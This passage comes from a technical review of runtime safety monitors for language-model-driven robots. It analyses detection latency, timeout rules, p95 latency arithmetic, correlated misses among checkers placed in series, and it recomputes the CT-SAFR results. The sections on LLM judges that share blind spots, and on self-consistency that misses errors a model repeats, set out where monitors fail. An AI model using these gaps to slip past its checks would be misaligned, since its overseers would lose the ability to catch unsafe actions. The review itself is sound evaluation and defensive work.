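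STAC's real delay would be even longer. The researchers considered it too slow to run live, so they ran it on recordings. They set the alarm time to the time step at which the score crossed the threshold, which leaves out the time STAC needs to compute the score. The penalised detection time also assumes that someone notices every missed failure when the run ends, which may be long after the harm.

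### What happens at a missed deadline

When a checker doesn't finish in time, the robot needs a rule for what to do. Suppose a checker times out on 5% of unsafe cases and 5% of safe ones. When it finishes, it detects 95% of unsafe cases and wrongly stops 3% of safe ones. If the robot treats a timeout as a pass, the detection rate is 0.95 × 95%, or about 90%. If it treats a timeout as a stop, the false-positive rate is 0.95 × 3% + 5%, or about 7.9%.

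| Rule for timeouts | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Precision if 2% of cases are unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No timeouts occur | 95.0% | 3.0% | 39% |
| Timeouts pass | 90.3% | 2.9% | 39% |
| Timeouts block | 95.3% | 7.9% | 20% |

If the checker passes every case on which it times out, the miss rate nearly doubles, from 5% to 9.8%. If it blocks those cases instead, the false-positive rate more than doubles and the precision halves, so four in five alarms would be false. Blocking also raises the detection rate slightly, because some timeouts stop unsafe cases that the checker would otherwise have missed.

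This calculation assumes that safe and unsafe cases time out equally often. A language-model judge may well take longer on crowded scenes or complicated instructions, which could also involve more hazards. Suppose 20% of unsafe cases time out but only 4.7% of safe ones. With 2% of cases unsafe, the overall timeout rate is still 5%, but if cases that time out are allowed to pass, the detection rate falls to 76%. Evaluators should therefore report timeouts separately for safe and unsafe cases.

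They should also set the deadline before the test and apply the robot's rule to every late verdict. A benchmark that waits for every answer, however late, gives the results in the first row of the table, which the robot will not achieve in operation.

The better rule depends on whether stopping is safe. Before a robot starts a task, waiting does little harm, so blocking makes sense. Halfway through a task, freezing can be dangerous, as with the hot pan, so the robot might slow down and move away from people until the check finishes. Even if the robot proceeds after a timeout, the check should continue, because a late alarm can still interrupt a long motion.

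Timeouts may also come in clusters. VLA-TuG makes 150 checks a minute, so a 5% timeout rate could mean about eight separate timeouts in a minute or one network failure lasting three seconds. If a timeout blocks the robot's action, the separate timeouts interrupt the robot about eight times and the network failure interrupts it once. If a timeout lets the action through, the network failure leaves the robot unchecked for three seconds, long enough for a person to walk almost five metres.

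### Why the p95 times of stages do not add up

Developers often describe a checker's speed by its p95 latency, the time within which 95% of checks finish. A check usually has several stages, such as processing the image, sending it over a network and running the judging model. The sum of the stages' p95 latencies can differ greatly from the p95 latency of the whole check.

Suppose three independent stages each take 10 ms in 96% of cases and 200 ms in the other 4%. Each stage then has a p95 latency of 10 ms, and the three p95 values add up to 30 ms. But the chance that all three stages take 10 ms is only 0.96^3, or 88.5%.

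| Slow stages | Share of checks | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.5% | 30 ms |
| One | 11.1% | 220 ms |
| Two or three | 0.5% | 410 or 600 ms |

Fewer than 95% of checks finish within the 30 ms sum, so the whole check's p95 latency is higher, at 220 ms, over seven times the sum. With a latency budget of 100 ms, more than one check in nine would miss the deadline, even though a team relying on the sum would think it had plenty of time.

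The sum of the stages' p95 latencies can also be too high. If each stage is slow in 6% of cases instead of 4%, its p95 latency is 200 ms and the sum is 600 ms. At most one stage is slow in about 99% of checks, so the true p95 latency of the whole check is still 220 ms.

Dependence between the stages changes the result again. If an overloaded computer slows all three stages at once in 4% of cases, 96% of checks finish in 30 ms and the other 4% take 600 ms. The p95 latency is therefore 30 ms. The average latency of the whole check is always the sum of the stages' averages, whether or not the stages are independent. In the original example, each stage takes 17.6 ms on average, so the whole check takes 52.8 ms on average.

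Timing the complete path from the camera to the motors is better, but a team that can measure only the separate stages can still calculate a safe limit. For three stages, it finds the time that each stage exceeds in at most 1.67% of cases and adds the three times together. The whole check exceeds this sum in at most 5% of cases, even if the stages are dependent. In the example, the limit is 600 ms, which is far too pessimistic.

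A p95 latency within the budget is also a weak requirement, because at 150 checks a minute, seven or eight take longer than that. The share of checks that miss the deadline is more useful, and it is easy to measure because nobody has to label the cases as safe or unsafe. By the same arithmetic as for missed hazards, if 2,995 checks all meet the deadline, the team can be 95% confident that at most one in 1,000 is late. Running that many takes about 20 minutes at 150 checks a minute, but delays cluster, so the team should spread the test over several days. It should also run the test on the robot's own computer and network.

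### How fast the different designs are

Published running times range from less than a tenth of a millisecond to minutes, but they do not all include the same steps.

| Checker | Published time | What the time covers |
|---|---|---|
| FailureSpot | 0.03 ms | One score from the VLA's internal state |
| SAFE, recurrent version | 0.07 ms | One score from the VLA's internal state |
| VLA-TuG | 0.12 ms | One score from the VLA's internal state |
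| VLA-FAIL | 1 to 3 ms | Increase in the VLA's total computing time |
| STAC | 21.3 ms | One score from sampled motions |
| RoboSafe | 20 ms | Increase in verification and action time, probably without the language model's answer |
| VIRF | 1 to 2 s | Logical check of one plan step |

The times for FailureSpot, SAFE, VLA-TuG and STAC come from Podolinsky and colleagues, who ran all four on a graphics processor. **Learned failure scores** are fast because they reuse numbers the VLA has already computed. VLA-TuG adds about 0.2% to the 54 ms the VLA needs, and its score is ready before the robot starts the new chunk. On an ordinary processor it takes 0.9 ms, which is still negligible compared with a 400 ms step. A faster detector would barely help, because it would still have to wait for the VLA.

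Hardware matters more for methods that compare the current state with a large store of past states. One such method took 13 ms on the graphics processor but 369 ms on the ordinary processor. Adding the VLA's 54 ms brings the slower time to 423 ms, so the check would not finish within the 400 ms step.

**Repeated sampling** takes longer because the VLA has to produce additional motions. STAC samples many action chunks at each step and measures how much they differ from the previous step's chunks over the period that both cover. If STAC takes 21.3 ms, the VLA and the checker together would need about 75 ms, which fits into a 400 ms step and even into the 120 ms step of Podolinsky and colleagues' physical robot. But Seligmann and colleagues say that neither STAC nor FIPER's entropy score can run in real time with 32 samples. The two teams timed different VLAs, and the time also depends on the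 number of samples, so developers would have to time the method on their own robot.

VLA-FAIL avoids the extra samples. One of its two detectors measures how far the VLA's internal numbers are from those for its training data. The other compares the single chunk the VLA has just produced with the unexecuted part of the previous one. On a fast graphics processor, VLA-FAIL raised the total computing time from 136 to 139 ms for X-VLA and from 77 to 78 ms for π0.5. Seligmann and colleagues warn that any added delay can disturb the robot's control and lead it into unfamiliar situations. A slow checker could therefore cause some failures itself.

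A checker that computes quickly can still raise its alarm late. VLA-FAIL's second detector smooths its score, because a robot may change its plan once for good reasons and only repeated changes suggest a failure. Each new score is 90% of the previous score plus 10% of the latest measurement. If the measurement jumps to a higher level and stays there, the score takes seven steps to cover half the distance (1 − 0.9^7 = 52%). With 400 ms steps, that is 2.8 seconds, about a thousand times as long as the computation. The other detector needs no smoothing and tends to raise the alarm earlier, though less accurately. VLA-FAIL reacts to whichever alarm comes first.

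**Language-model judges** are harder to compare because it is often unclear what their timings include. *RoboSafe* reports 0.15 seconds per action with its guardrail and 0.13 without, counting both verification and carrying out the action. An increase of 20 ms would be remarkably small, because for each action RoboSafe has a vision-language model list the objects in the camera image, reason about the danger and write logical conditions, which a Python program then evaluates.

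The other times in the same comparison also suggest that the measurements leave out the time the model takes to answer. AgentSpec, which only applies hand-written rules, was the slowest at 0.23 seconds, while ThinkSafe, which asks a language model about every action, took 0.15. Even the unguarded agent has GPT-4o write out its reasoning before acting, which would hardly fit into 0.13 seconds. The published figure probably covers only running the finished conditions, so it cannot show whether RoboSafe would meet a latency budget. To find out, someone would have to time RoboSafe from when the camera image arrives to when it gives its verdict.

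Wu and colleagues also report several times for VIRF, the logic program that simulates plans. A single plan step takes one to two seconds, about 99% of which goes to logical reasoning. Their main results list a "verification latency" of 25.5 seconds, which they define as the time the verifier needs to check one plan. But the same column lists 15.2 seconds for a planner with no verifier, so the figure seems to include the language model's planning time. If so, checking and revising the plan would take about ten seconds.

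### Checking the whole plan before the robot moves

A check that takes seconds is too slow to react to someone walking towards the robot, but it may be fast enough before a task starts, when the robot is standing still and a slow verdict makes the user wait but endangers nobody. Wu and colleagues designed VIRF for checks before a task, not for reactive control.

Checking the whole plan can also reveal a hazard much earlier. In one VIRF example, a seven-step plan puts a metal pot in a microwave and switches it on. None of the first six steps meets the program's definition of danger, so a checker that examined one step at a time would intervene only when the robot was about to press the button. VIRF simulates all seven steps in advance and finds the problem before the robot picks up the pot.

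Checking seven steps one after another would take 7 to 14 seconds. To save time, VIRF first runs a quick simulation of the actions and saves the state of the scene after each one. It then checks all the saved states in parallel, so the total time depends on the slowest check. Wu and colleagues give a typical time of about three seconds.

The slowest of several checks is often much slower than a typical one. If a plan needs seven independent checks and each has a 5% chance of exceeding a time limit, there is a 30% chance that at least one will exceed it (1 − 0.95^7). Longer plans are therefore more likely to exceed the limit, even on a computer that can check every step at once.

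The logical check also needs a description of the scene, which takes much longer to produce than the check itself. VIRF's perception software took an average of 168 seconds per scene. Planning and verification took another 25.5 seconds, so it took over three minutes to get from the camera image to an approved plan. A faster method took 85 seconds, but its descriptions were only 36% accurate, compared with 76% for the slower one. VIRF's main results exclude these perception delays because they used hand-checked descriptions.

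In three minutes, someone could put a fork in the microwave or a child could enter the kitchen, and the approved plan might no longer be safe. The risk is greater in a long task, because the last steps may rely on facts from many minutes earlier. The robot could recheck the facts relevant to each step just before carrying it out. For the microwave, it would only need to look inside, which should be much faster than describing the whole kitchen again. Checking the plan in advance therefore reduces the work left for the fast checks during the task, but it cannot replace them.

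### A fast detector backed by a slow reasoner

Some hazards that appear during the task still need careful reasoning. A fast detector may register that something is unusual without telling whether it is dangerous or what the robot should do. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) proposes a solution and applies it to quadrotors and autonomous vehicles.

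In this design, a language model converts the robot's observations into lists of numbers, and a fast classifier uses these to identify unusual situations. A larger language model starts only when the classifier flags an anomaly. It reasons about the anomaly and chooses among several fallback plans. Meanwhile, the motion planner allows only movements that leave the robot able to carry out any of those plans. A drone, for example, would stay close enough to its possible landing sites to reach any of them.

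The time the slow reasoner takes therefore limits how the robot may move while it waits. Suppose a household robot is carrying a hot pan at 0.5 m/s, the only safe place to put it down is 0.8 m ahead, and the robot cannot easily turn back. If the reasoner needs two seconds, the robot will have travelled a metre and passed the spot. To avoid this, it must slow to below 0.4 m/s as soon as the fast detector raises the alarm. The reasoner can also time out, so the robot needs a default action for when no answer arrives.

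With this arrangement, only the fast detector has to meet the short latency budget. But if the fast detector misses a hazard, the slow reasoner never examines it. False alarms also slow the robot, even if the reasoner dismisses every one. If the fast detector runs 150 checks a minute and wrongly flags 5% of them, in separate incidents that each take two seconds to resolve, the robot spends a quarter of its time moving cautiously.

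*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) combines STAC with a vision-language model that answers questions about video of the robot. STAC detects erratic motion, while the vision-language model can recognise a robot that moves smoothly but makes no progress. This model runs without waiting for an alarm from STAC, so it can detect failures that STAC misses, but it takes longer than STAC. Like STAC, VLA-FAIL can miss a robot that confidently ignores its instruction, and Seligmann and colleagues suggest adding a vision-language model for such cases.

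*Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does much of its slow reasoning before anything goes wrong. During normal operation, the system occasionally uses large models to look for possible failures and safe places to retreat to. When a monitor raises an alarm, the robot already has a destination and only needs to plan a safe path there. This removes much of the delay after an alarm, but the prepared destinations, like VIRF's scene description, could be out of date.

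VLA-TuG can help choose a response without a slow model, because it also predicts which of ten types of failure is coming, such as a bad grasp or a lack of progress. Podolinsky and colleagues suggest preparing for the riskiest of the three most likely types, for instance by stopping, retrying or calling a person. The predictions are still weak on unseen tasks with the physical robot, where they matter most. VLA-TuG's top prediction there was only 8% more accurate, in relative terms, than always predicting the most common type.

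The same team also demonstrated a fast-and-slow arrangement in which an alarm pauses the VLA, and a larger model or a fixed rule then corrects the motion. In simulation, VLA-TuG raised the alarm before the robot could drop a bowl into the wrong compartment of a dish drainer. The system moved the gripper left, the VLA resumed, and the task succeeded. The researchers did not measure how often such corrections work. Pausing was safe here because a robot can hold an empty bowl for as long as the larger model needs. To test the arrangement for a hot pan, an evaluator would have to include the larger model's real delays and count a case as a success only if the robot stayed safe throughout the wait.

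## How the errors of several checks combine: CT-SAFR recomputed

Developers often put several checkers in series, so that the robot acts only if all of them allow the action. Adding a checker can raise the detection rate and the false-positive rate, but can't lower either. How much each rate rises depends on whether the checkers make their mistakes on the same cases. The paper on CT-SAFR, a system with four layers of checks for a simulated warehouse robot, reports both separate rates for the layers and combined rates, so readers can recompute much of the result.

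### The rules for checks in series

A series misses an unsafe case only if every checker in it does. If two checkers with miss rates m₁ and m₂ err independently, the rates multiply:

joint miss rate = m₁ × m₂

Two checkers that each miss 10% of unsafe cases would then miss 1% together. If their misses have a correlation φ, which is 0 for independent misses, the formula gains a second term:

joint miss rate = m₁ × m₂ + φ × √(m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂))

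The joint rate can never exceed the lower of the two single rates, because the better checker still stops everything it would stop alone.

By contrast, one mistaken checker is enough to cause a false stop. The joint false-positive rate is at least the largest single rate, and equals it when the checker with that rate also stops every case the others wrongly stop. It is at most the sum of the single rates, and equals that sum when no two checkers wrongly stop the same case. For two checkers with independent errors and false-positive rates f₁ and f₂, the joint rate is 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂).

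The table applies these rules to two checkers that each miss 10% of unsafe cases and wrongly stop 5% of safe ones.

| Correlation of their errors | Joint miss rate | Joint false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 9.8% |
| 0.4 | 4.6% | 7.9% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 5.0% |

Correlation therefore makes a series of checks less protective but also less disruptive. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example of both effects. Patients took the same stool test for bowel cancer twice, and a positive result on either occasion counted as positive. One test detected 90% of cancers, so two independent tests should have detected 99%. The pair still detected 90%, because the second test also missed the one cancer that the first had missed. Only ten patients had cancer, so this figure is very uncertain. Among the 1,299 patients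 without cancer, the pair gave false positives for 13.6%, while independence would predict 18.9%.

### When language models check each other

A language model that checks another may make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

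Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, had models judge solutions to puzzles, mathematics and knowledge questions. The better a model was at solving the problems, the more likely it was to accept a wrong solution that it or a closely related model had written. Checking solutions from unrelated models brought the largest gains. When a robot's planner and checker are both language models, a detection rate measured on hazards that people wrote may therefore be too high for hazards that the checker's own model family produces.

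Two checkers can also miss the same actions. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured this on 560 software-agent actions that a checker should have blocked, such as deleting a database. One checker was a set of 174 text-matching rules, and the others were language-model judges.

| Pair | Miss rates alone | Joint miss rate if independent | Measured joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
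| Rules and a judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 cases) |
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 cases) |

Each of these two judges missed 59 cases, or 10.5% of the total, and 29 of those cases were the same. Each judge therefore missed 49% of the cases that the other missed. The miss rate of a later check should therefore be measured on the cases that the earlier checks let through.

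Yang expresses the result as a number of equivalent independent layers:

equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(typical single miss rate)

The typical rate is the geometric mean of the single rates. For the two judges, ln(0.052) / ln(0.105) is about 1.3, so the second judge added only about a third of what an independent one would have. Choosing a judge from another company hardly helped. Pairs that included a DeepSeek model were worth 1.3 to 1.4 layers, compared with 1.2 to 1.3 for pairs from a single company.

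Adding more judges has the same problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.39 among nine models judging text. The design effect used earlier for similar test cases also applies here, so the nine are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been below one. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones.

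Combining a language model with fixed rules looks better, but Yang stresses that the data do not prove their errors are independent. The rules missed 53% of the dangerous actions in one group of cases, which involved cloud services and other areas the rules did not cover. On another team's collection of risky commands, the errors of the rules and the language-model judges were clearly correlated. The study also did not test attacks adapted to the checkers. Miss rates depended on whether a request for human review counted as a stop. One judge missed 1.4% of dangerous actions if it did and 9.8% if it did not.

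### Asking the same model five times

CT-SAFR's third layer relies partly on agreement among several answers from one model, which works when the model's mistakes vary from one answer to the next. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked language models factual questions, drew 15 extra answers to each, and separated errors that the model repeated every time from errors that varied. They then tested a detector that measures disagreement among the answers. For a Mistral model with 12 billion parameters, the detector's area under the ROC curve on two sets of questions was 0.82 and 0.91 when the errors varied, but 0.36 and 0.45, worse than guessing, when the model repeated its errors.

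Larger models made fewer varying errors, but about as many repeated errors, or slightly more. Drawing more samples doesn't solve this, because if a model's most likely answer is wrong, more samples only strengthen the majority for it (*When Self-Consistency Backfires*, 2026). Longer reasoning may make agreement even less informative. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared the same models with reasoning on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers matched more often with reasoning on.

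A different model can help here. A larger Llama model consistently made the same error as a Qwen model on only 9.6% of the questions where the Qwen model repeated its error. Kim, Garg and colleagues found high agreement between models, but their questions offered a few fixed answers, which makes models more likely to agree by chance.

### CT-SAFR's four layers

Temel (2026), in *CT-SAFR*, presented the system at the IEEE Conference on Artificial Intelligence in May 2026. A small language model, Mistral-7B, writes out its reasoning before the simulated robot acts, and CT-SAFR checks that reasoning in four layers:

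1. The structural layer looks for circular arguments, unsupported claims and steps that do not follow from each other. If it finds a fault, the model writes new reasoning, up to three times.
2. The physical layer extracts the proposed action and tests it against geometric rules. For example, the robot must stay more than 1.5 metres from a worker who is moving and 0.8 metres from one who is standing still. A violation halts the robot.
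3. The semantic layer compares the reasoning with stored facts and samples five new lines of reasoning. If most of them lead to the same action, the robot carries it out, at reduced speed when agreement is moderate. If fewer than half agree, a person decides.
4. The interpretability layer shows an operator a summary, warnings and a measure of confidence.

The paper's rules for agreement are inconsistent when four out of five votes agree, which is a common result. The text requires more than 80% agreement for the robot to act normally, but the printed algorithm also accepts exactly 80%.

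The test set had 500 warehouse scenarios, of which 300 were nominal (ordinary tasks), 125 were edge cases and 75 were adversarial. Temel reports these results:

| Layer | Detection rate for its own kind of issue | False-positive rate | p95 latency | Share of issues caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 98.7% | 1.2% | 12 ms | 15% |
| Physical | 99.8% | 0.3% | 45 ms | 28% |
| Semantic | 94.2% | 3.1% | 380 ms | 42% |
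| Interpretability | 94.0% | – | 25 ms | 15% |
| Combined | 96.4% | 4.6% | 462 ms | 100% |

### How many hallucinations did the test contain?

The paper's headline result is that the semantic layer detects 94.2% of hallucinations, with a 95% confidence interval of 91.8% to 95.9%. That interval is exactly the Wilson interval for 471 successes in 500, so the calculation treats all 500 scenarios as if they contained a hallucination. This is very unlikely, because 300 of them were ordinary tasks. The denominator should be the number of scenarios that contained a hallucination, which the paper doesn't give.

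In a separate test of 1,000 simulated hours, 18.3% of the robot's outputs were unsafe without CT-SAFR. Applying that share to the 500 scenarios gives a rough estimate of 92 unsafe ones. If 42% of those had semantic faults, about 38 contained a hallucination. The unsafe share could be higher, because 40% of the scenarios were designed to be difficult. The table also shows the interval if all 200 difficult scenarios and none of the nominal ones were unsafe.

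| Assumed number of hallucinations | Number caught | 95% interval (Wilson) |
|---|---|---|
| 500, as in the published interval | 471 | 91.8% to 95.9% |
| 84, if all 200 difficult scenarios were unsafe | 79 | 86.8% to 97.4% |
| 38, if 18.3% of scenarios were unsafe | 36 | 82.7% to 98.5% |

With 38 hallucinations, the layer's true miss rate could be anywhere from 1.5% to 17%. Temel ran the test three times, but repeating the same scenarios adds little information about other hallucinations.

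The detection rate could also be read less favourably, because the caption of the results table defines it as "accuracy within each layer's issue domain". If 471 is the number of correct verdicts on all 500 scenarios, the layer made 29 errors. Since 38 scenarios contain hallucinations, a layer that never raised an alarm would be right on the other 462, an accuracy of 92.4%. The reported false-positive rate of 3.1% would account for about 14 of the 29 errors. The other 15 would be missed hallucinations, giving a detection rate of about 61%. Temel may not have measured the rate this way, but the published figures do not rule it out.

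### What the combined rates combine

The combined detection rate of 96.4% is a weighted average:

0.15 × 98.7% + 0.28 × 99.8% + 0.42 × 94.2% + 0.15 × 94.0% = 96.4%

This formula assumes that only one layer can catch each issue. It gives no credit for a semantic fault that the physical layer happens to stop, although such overlap is the main reason to use several layers. If the separate rates are correct, the true combined rate should therefore be at least 96.4%. (The weights are shares of the issues caught, not of all issues, but correcting for this only lowers the result to 96.3%.)

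The last term, 94.0%, doesn't belong in the average because it is the accuracy of human operators, not a detection rate. The operators judged 50 scenarios with the help of CT-SAFR's display, and their accuracy without it was 78%. If 94.0% means 47 of 50 correct decisions, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 83.8% to 97.9%.

Operators took 4.7 seconds on average to respond, but the 25 ms listed for this layer covers only preparing the display. CT-SAFR therefore cannot achieve its full 96.4% detection rate within 462 ms. Without the operator's term, the sum is 82.3%, which would be the software's own detection rate if the automatic layers caught none of the issues credited to the operator.

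The combined false-positive rate is more reliable. Temel calculates it as 1 − (0.988 × 0.997 × 0.969), or 4.6%, assuming that the three automatic layers err independently. By the rule for checks in series, the true rate must lie between 3.1%, the largest single rate, and 4.6%, the sum of the three. The published figure is therefore practically the worst case, and correlated errors could only lower it. These limits do not account for uncertainty in the single rates, and Temel does not report how many safe cases those rates are based on.

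### Why more unsafe outputs remain than the detection rate implies

Over the 1,000 simulated hours, CT-SAFR reduced the share of unsafe outputs from 18.3% to 2.4%, a cut of 87%. A checker that stopped 96.4% of unsafe outputs would leave only 0.7%. The types of issue in the two tests may have differed, but that cannot explain the gap, because even if every issue had been the type with the lowest detection rate, 94.0%, only 1.1% of outputs would have remained unsafe.

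Regenerated answers could account for part of the gap. When CT-SAFR rejects an answer, the model may produce another unsafe one, which the checks may miss. If each rejected answer led to up to three new attempts, each with the original 18.3% chance of being unsafe, about 0.8% of the final outputs would be unsafe. If every new attempt after an unsafe answer were also unsafe, the figure would be 18.3% × (1 − 0.964⁴), or 2.5%, very close to the reported one. But that assumption is extreme, and in the printed algorithm only structural faults lead to new reasoning.

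The reduced-speed mode is another possible cause. When agreement is moderate, the semantic layer may correctly detect a problem, but the robot still acts, only more slowly. Temel could have counted such a case as both a detection and an unsafe output.

Some outputs may also have skipped the semantic layer, since CT-SAFR uses only the structural and physical layers for routine tasks. In a separate comparison, 12.7% of outputs remained unsafe without the semantic layer. If about 14% of outputs had taken this shorter route and the rest had received the full check, 2.4% of all outputs would have remained unsafe. This explanation is quite plausible, but the paper does not state how many outputs took each route.

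The algorithm as printed could also let the robot carry out an action that the physical layer never tested against its geometric rules. The physical layer checks the action from the original reasoning. The semantic layer then samples five new lines of reasoning and returns the action that most of them lead to, which can be a different one. The printed algorithm does not send this new action back to the physical layer, though the actual software might.

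The paper also omits the number of outputs in the 1,000 hours, so readers cannot calculate an interval for the 2.4%. Its other figures do little to help estimate that number. Physical violations are 28% of the issues, so they would affect about 5% of outputs. If each one caused an emergency stop, the four stops reported with CT-SAFR would imply only about 80 outputs in 1,000 hours. More likely, halts before the robot moved did not count as emergency stops.

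### Removing one layer at a time

Temel also tested CT-SAFR with some layers switched off. Removing the interpretability layer left the unsafe rate at 2.4%, which Temel explains by saying that the layer affects how quickly people intervene, not detection. That contradicts the 15% of caught issues credited to the layer. If only operators could catch those issues, removing the layer should have raised the unsafe rate to about 5%.

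The other results can be used to test whether the layers miss unsafe outputs independently. With only one layer switched on, the share of unsafe outputs was 14.5% for the structural layer, 9.3% for the physical layer and 11.2% for the semantic layer. If the layers miss independently, the share left by any two together should equal the product of their individual shares divided by the original 18.3%. Each upper limit in the table is the lowest rate reported for any smaller set of the same layers.

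| Layers in use | Unsafe outputs, reported | Expected if independent | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical and semantic | 5.8% | 5.7% | 9.3% |
| Structural and semantic | 9.2% | 8.9% | 11.2% |
| Structural and physical | 12.7% | 7.4% | 9.3% |
| All three | 2.4% | 4.5% | 5.8% |

The physical and semantic layers behave almost exactly as independent checks would. This agrees with Yang's finding that rules and language models tend to miss different cases. However, the structural and physical layers together left 12.7% unsafe, while the physical layer alone left 9.3%. This is impossible for simple checks in series on the same outputs, because adding a layer can only stop more outputs.

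By the same logic, the 2.4% unsafe rate for all three layers is too low. The semantic layer alone left 11.2% of outputs unsafe. Adding only the structural layer to it removed 2.0 points, and adding only the physical layer removed 5.4. Together, the two layers can remove at most 7.4 points, which would leave at least 3.8% unsafe.

Chance may explain the gap between 9.3% and 12.7%. If Temel ran each combination afresh on 500 scenarios, the language model would have produced different outputs each time, and the gap would be only about 1.7 standard errors. The outputs that later layers receive also change when the model reasons again after a structural fault. To avoid both problems, an evaluator can record one fixed set of outputs, run every layer on all of them and publish how often each pattern of verdicts occurred. Three layers have eight possible patterns, counted separately for safe and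 unsafe outputs. Readers could calculate the error rates of any combination from those 16 numbers.

### The timing, and the shorter route for routine tasks

The combined latency of 462 ms is the sum of the four layers' p95 times, which is generally not the p95 of the whole check. The paper's text gives the structural layer's 12 ms as a median, but the results table lists it as a p95.

Sampling takes most of the time, at 380 ms for five lines of reasoning and 760 ms for ten. Temel describes the samples as running in parallel, but the time grows in proportion to their number, as it would if they ran one after another at 76 ms each. Taking more samples makes the vote more reliable but slows the robot's reaction. Ten samples would bring the total to 842 ms, during which a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers about 1.3 metres of the 1.5-metre safety distance.

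Even 380 ms is little time to generate five written arguments. The model occupies 4.3 GB, and the graphics card normally has to read all of it from memory for each new token (a word or part of a word). The RTX 3090 used in the test reads about 936 GB per second, so each token takes at least 4.6 ms. Even if all five samples ran in parallel, each could contain at most about 80 tokens in 380 ms. The reasoning in the test must therefore have been brief, or the 380 ms excludes part of the work. If a robot needed longer reasoning, the vote would take longer.

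Routine tasks avoid this delay because they go through only the structural and physical layers, which together take 57 ms, but they also get much less protection. In tests with layers switched off, these two layers cut unsafe outputs from 18.3% to 12.7%, a 31% reduction. The physical layer alone achieved 49%, so the true figure for the pair may be higher, but both are far below the combined detection rate of 96.4%. No layer on this route compares the reasoning with stored facts or takes a vote, so a hallucination gets through unless it also produces a structural fault or breaks a geometric rule. Protection then depends on CT-SAFR correctly identifying which tasks are routine, and Temel reports no error rate for that decision.
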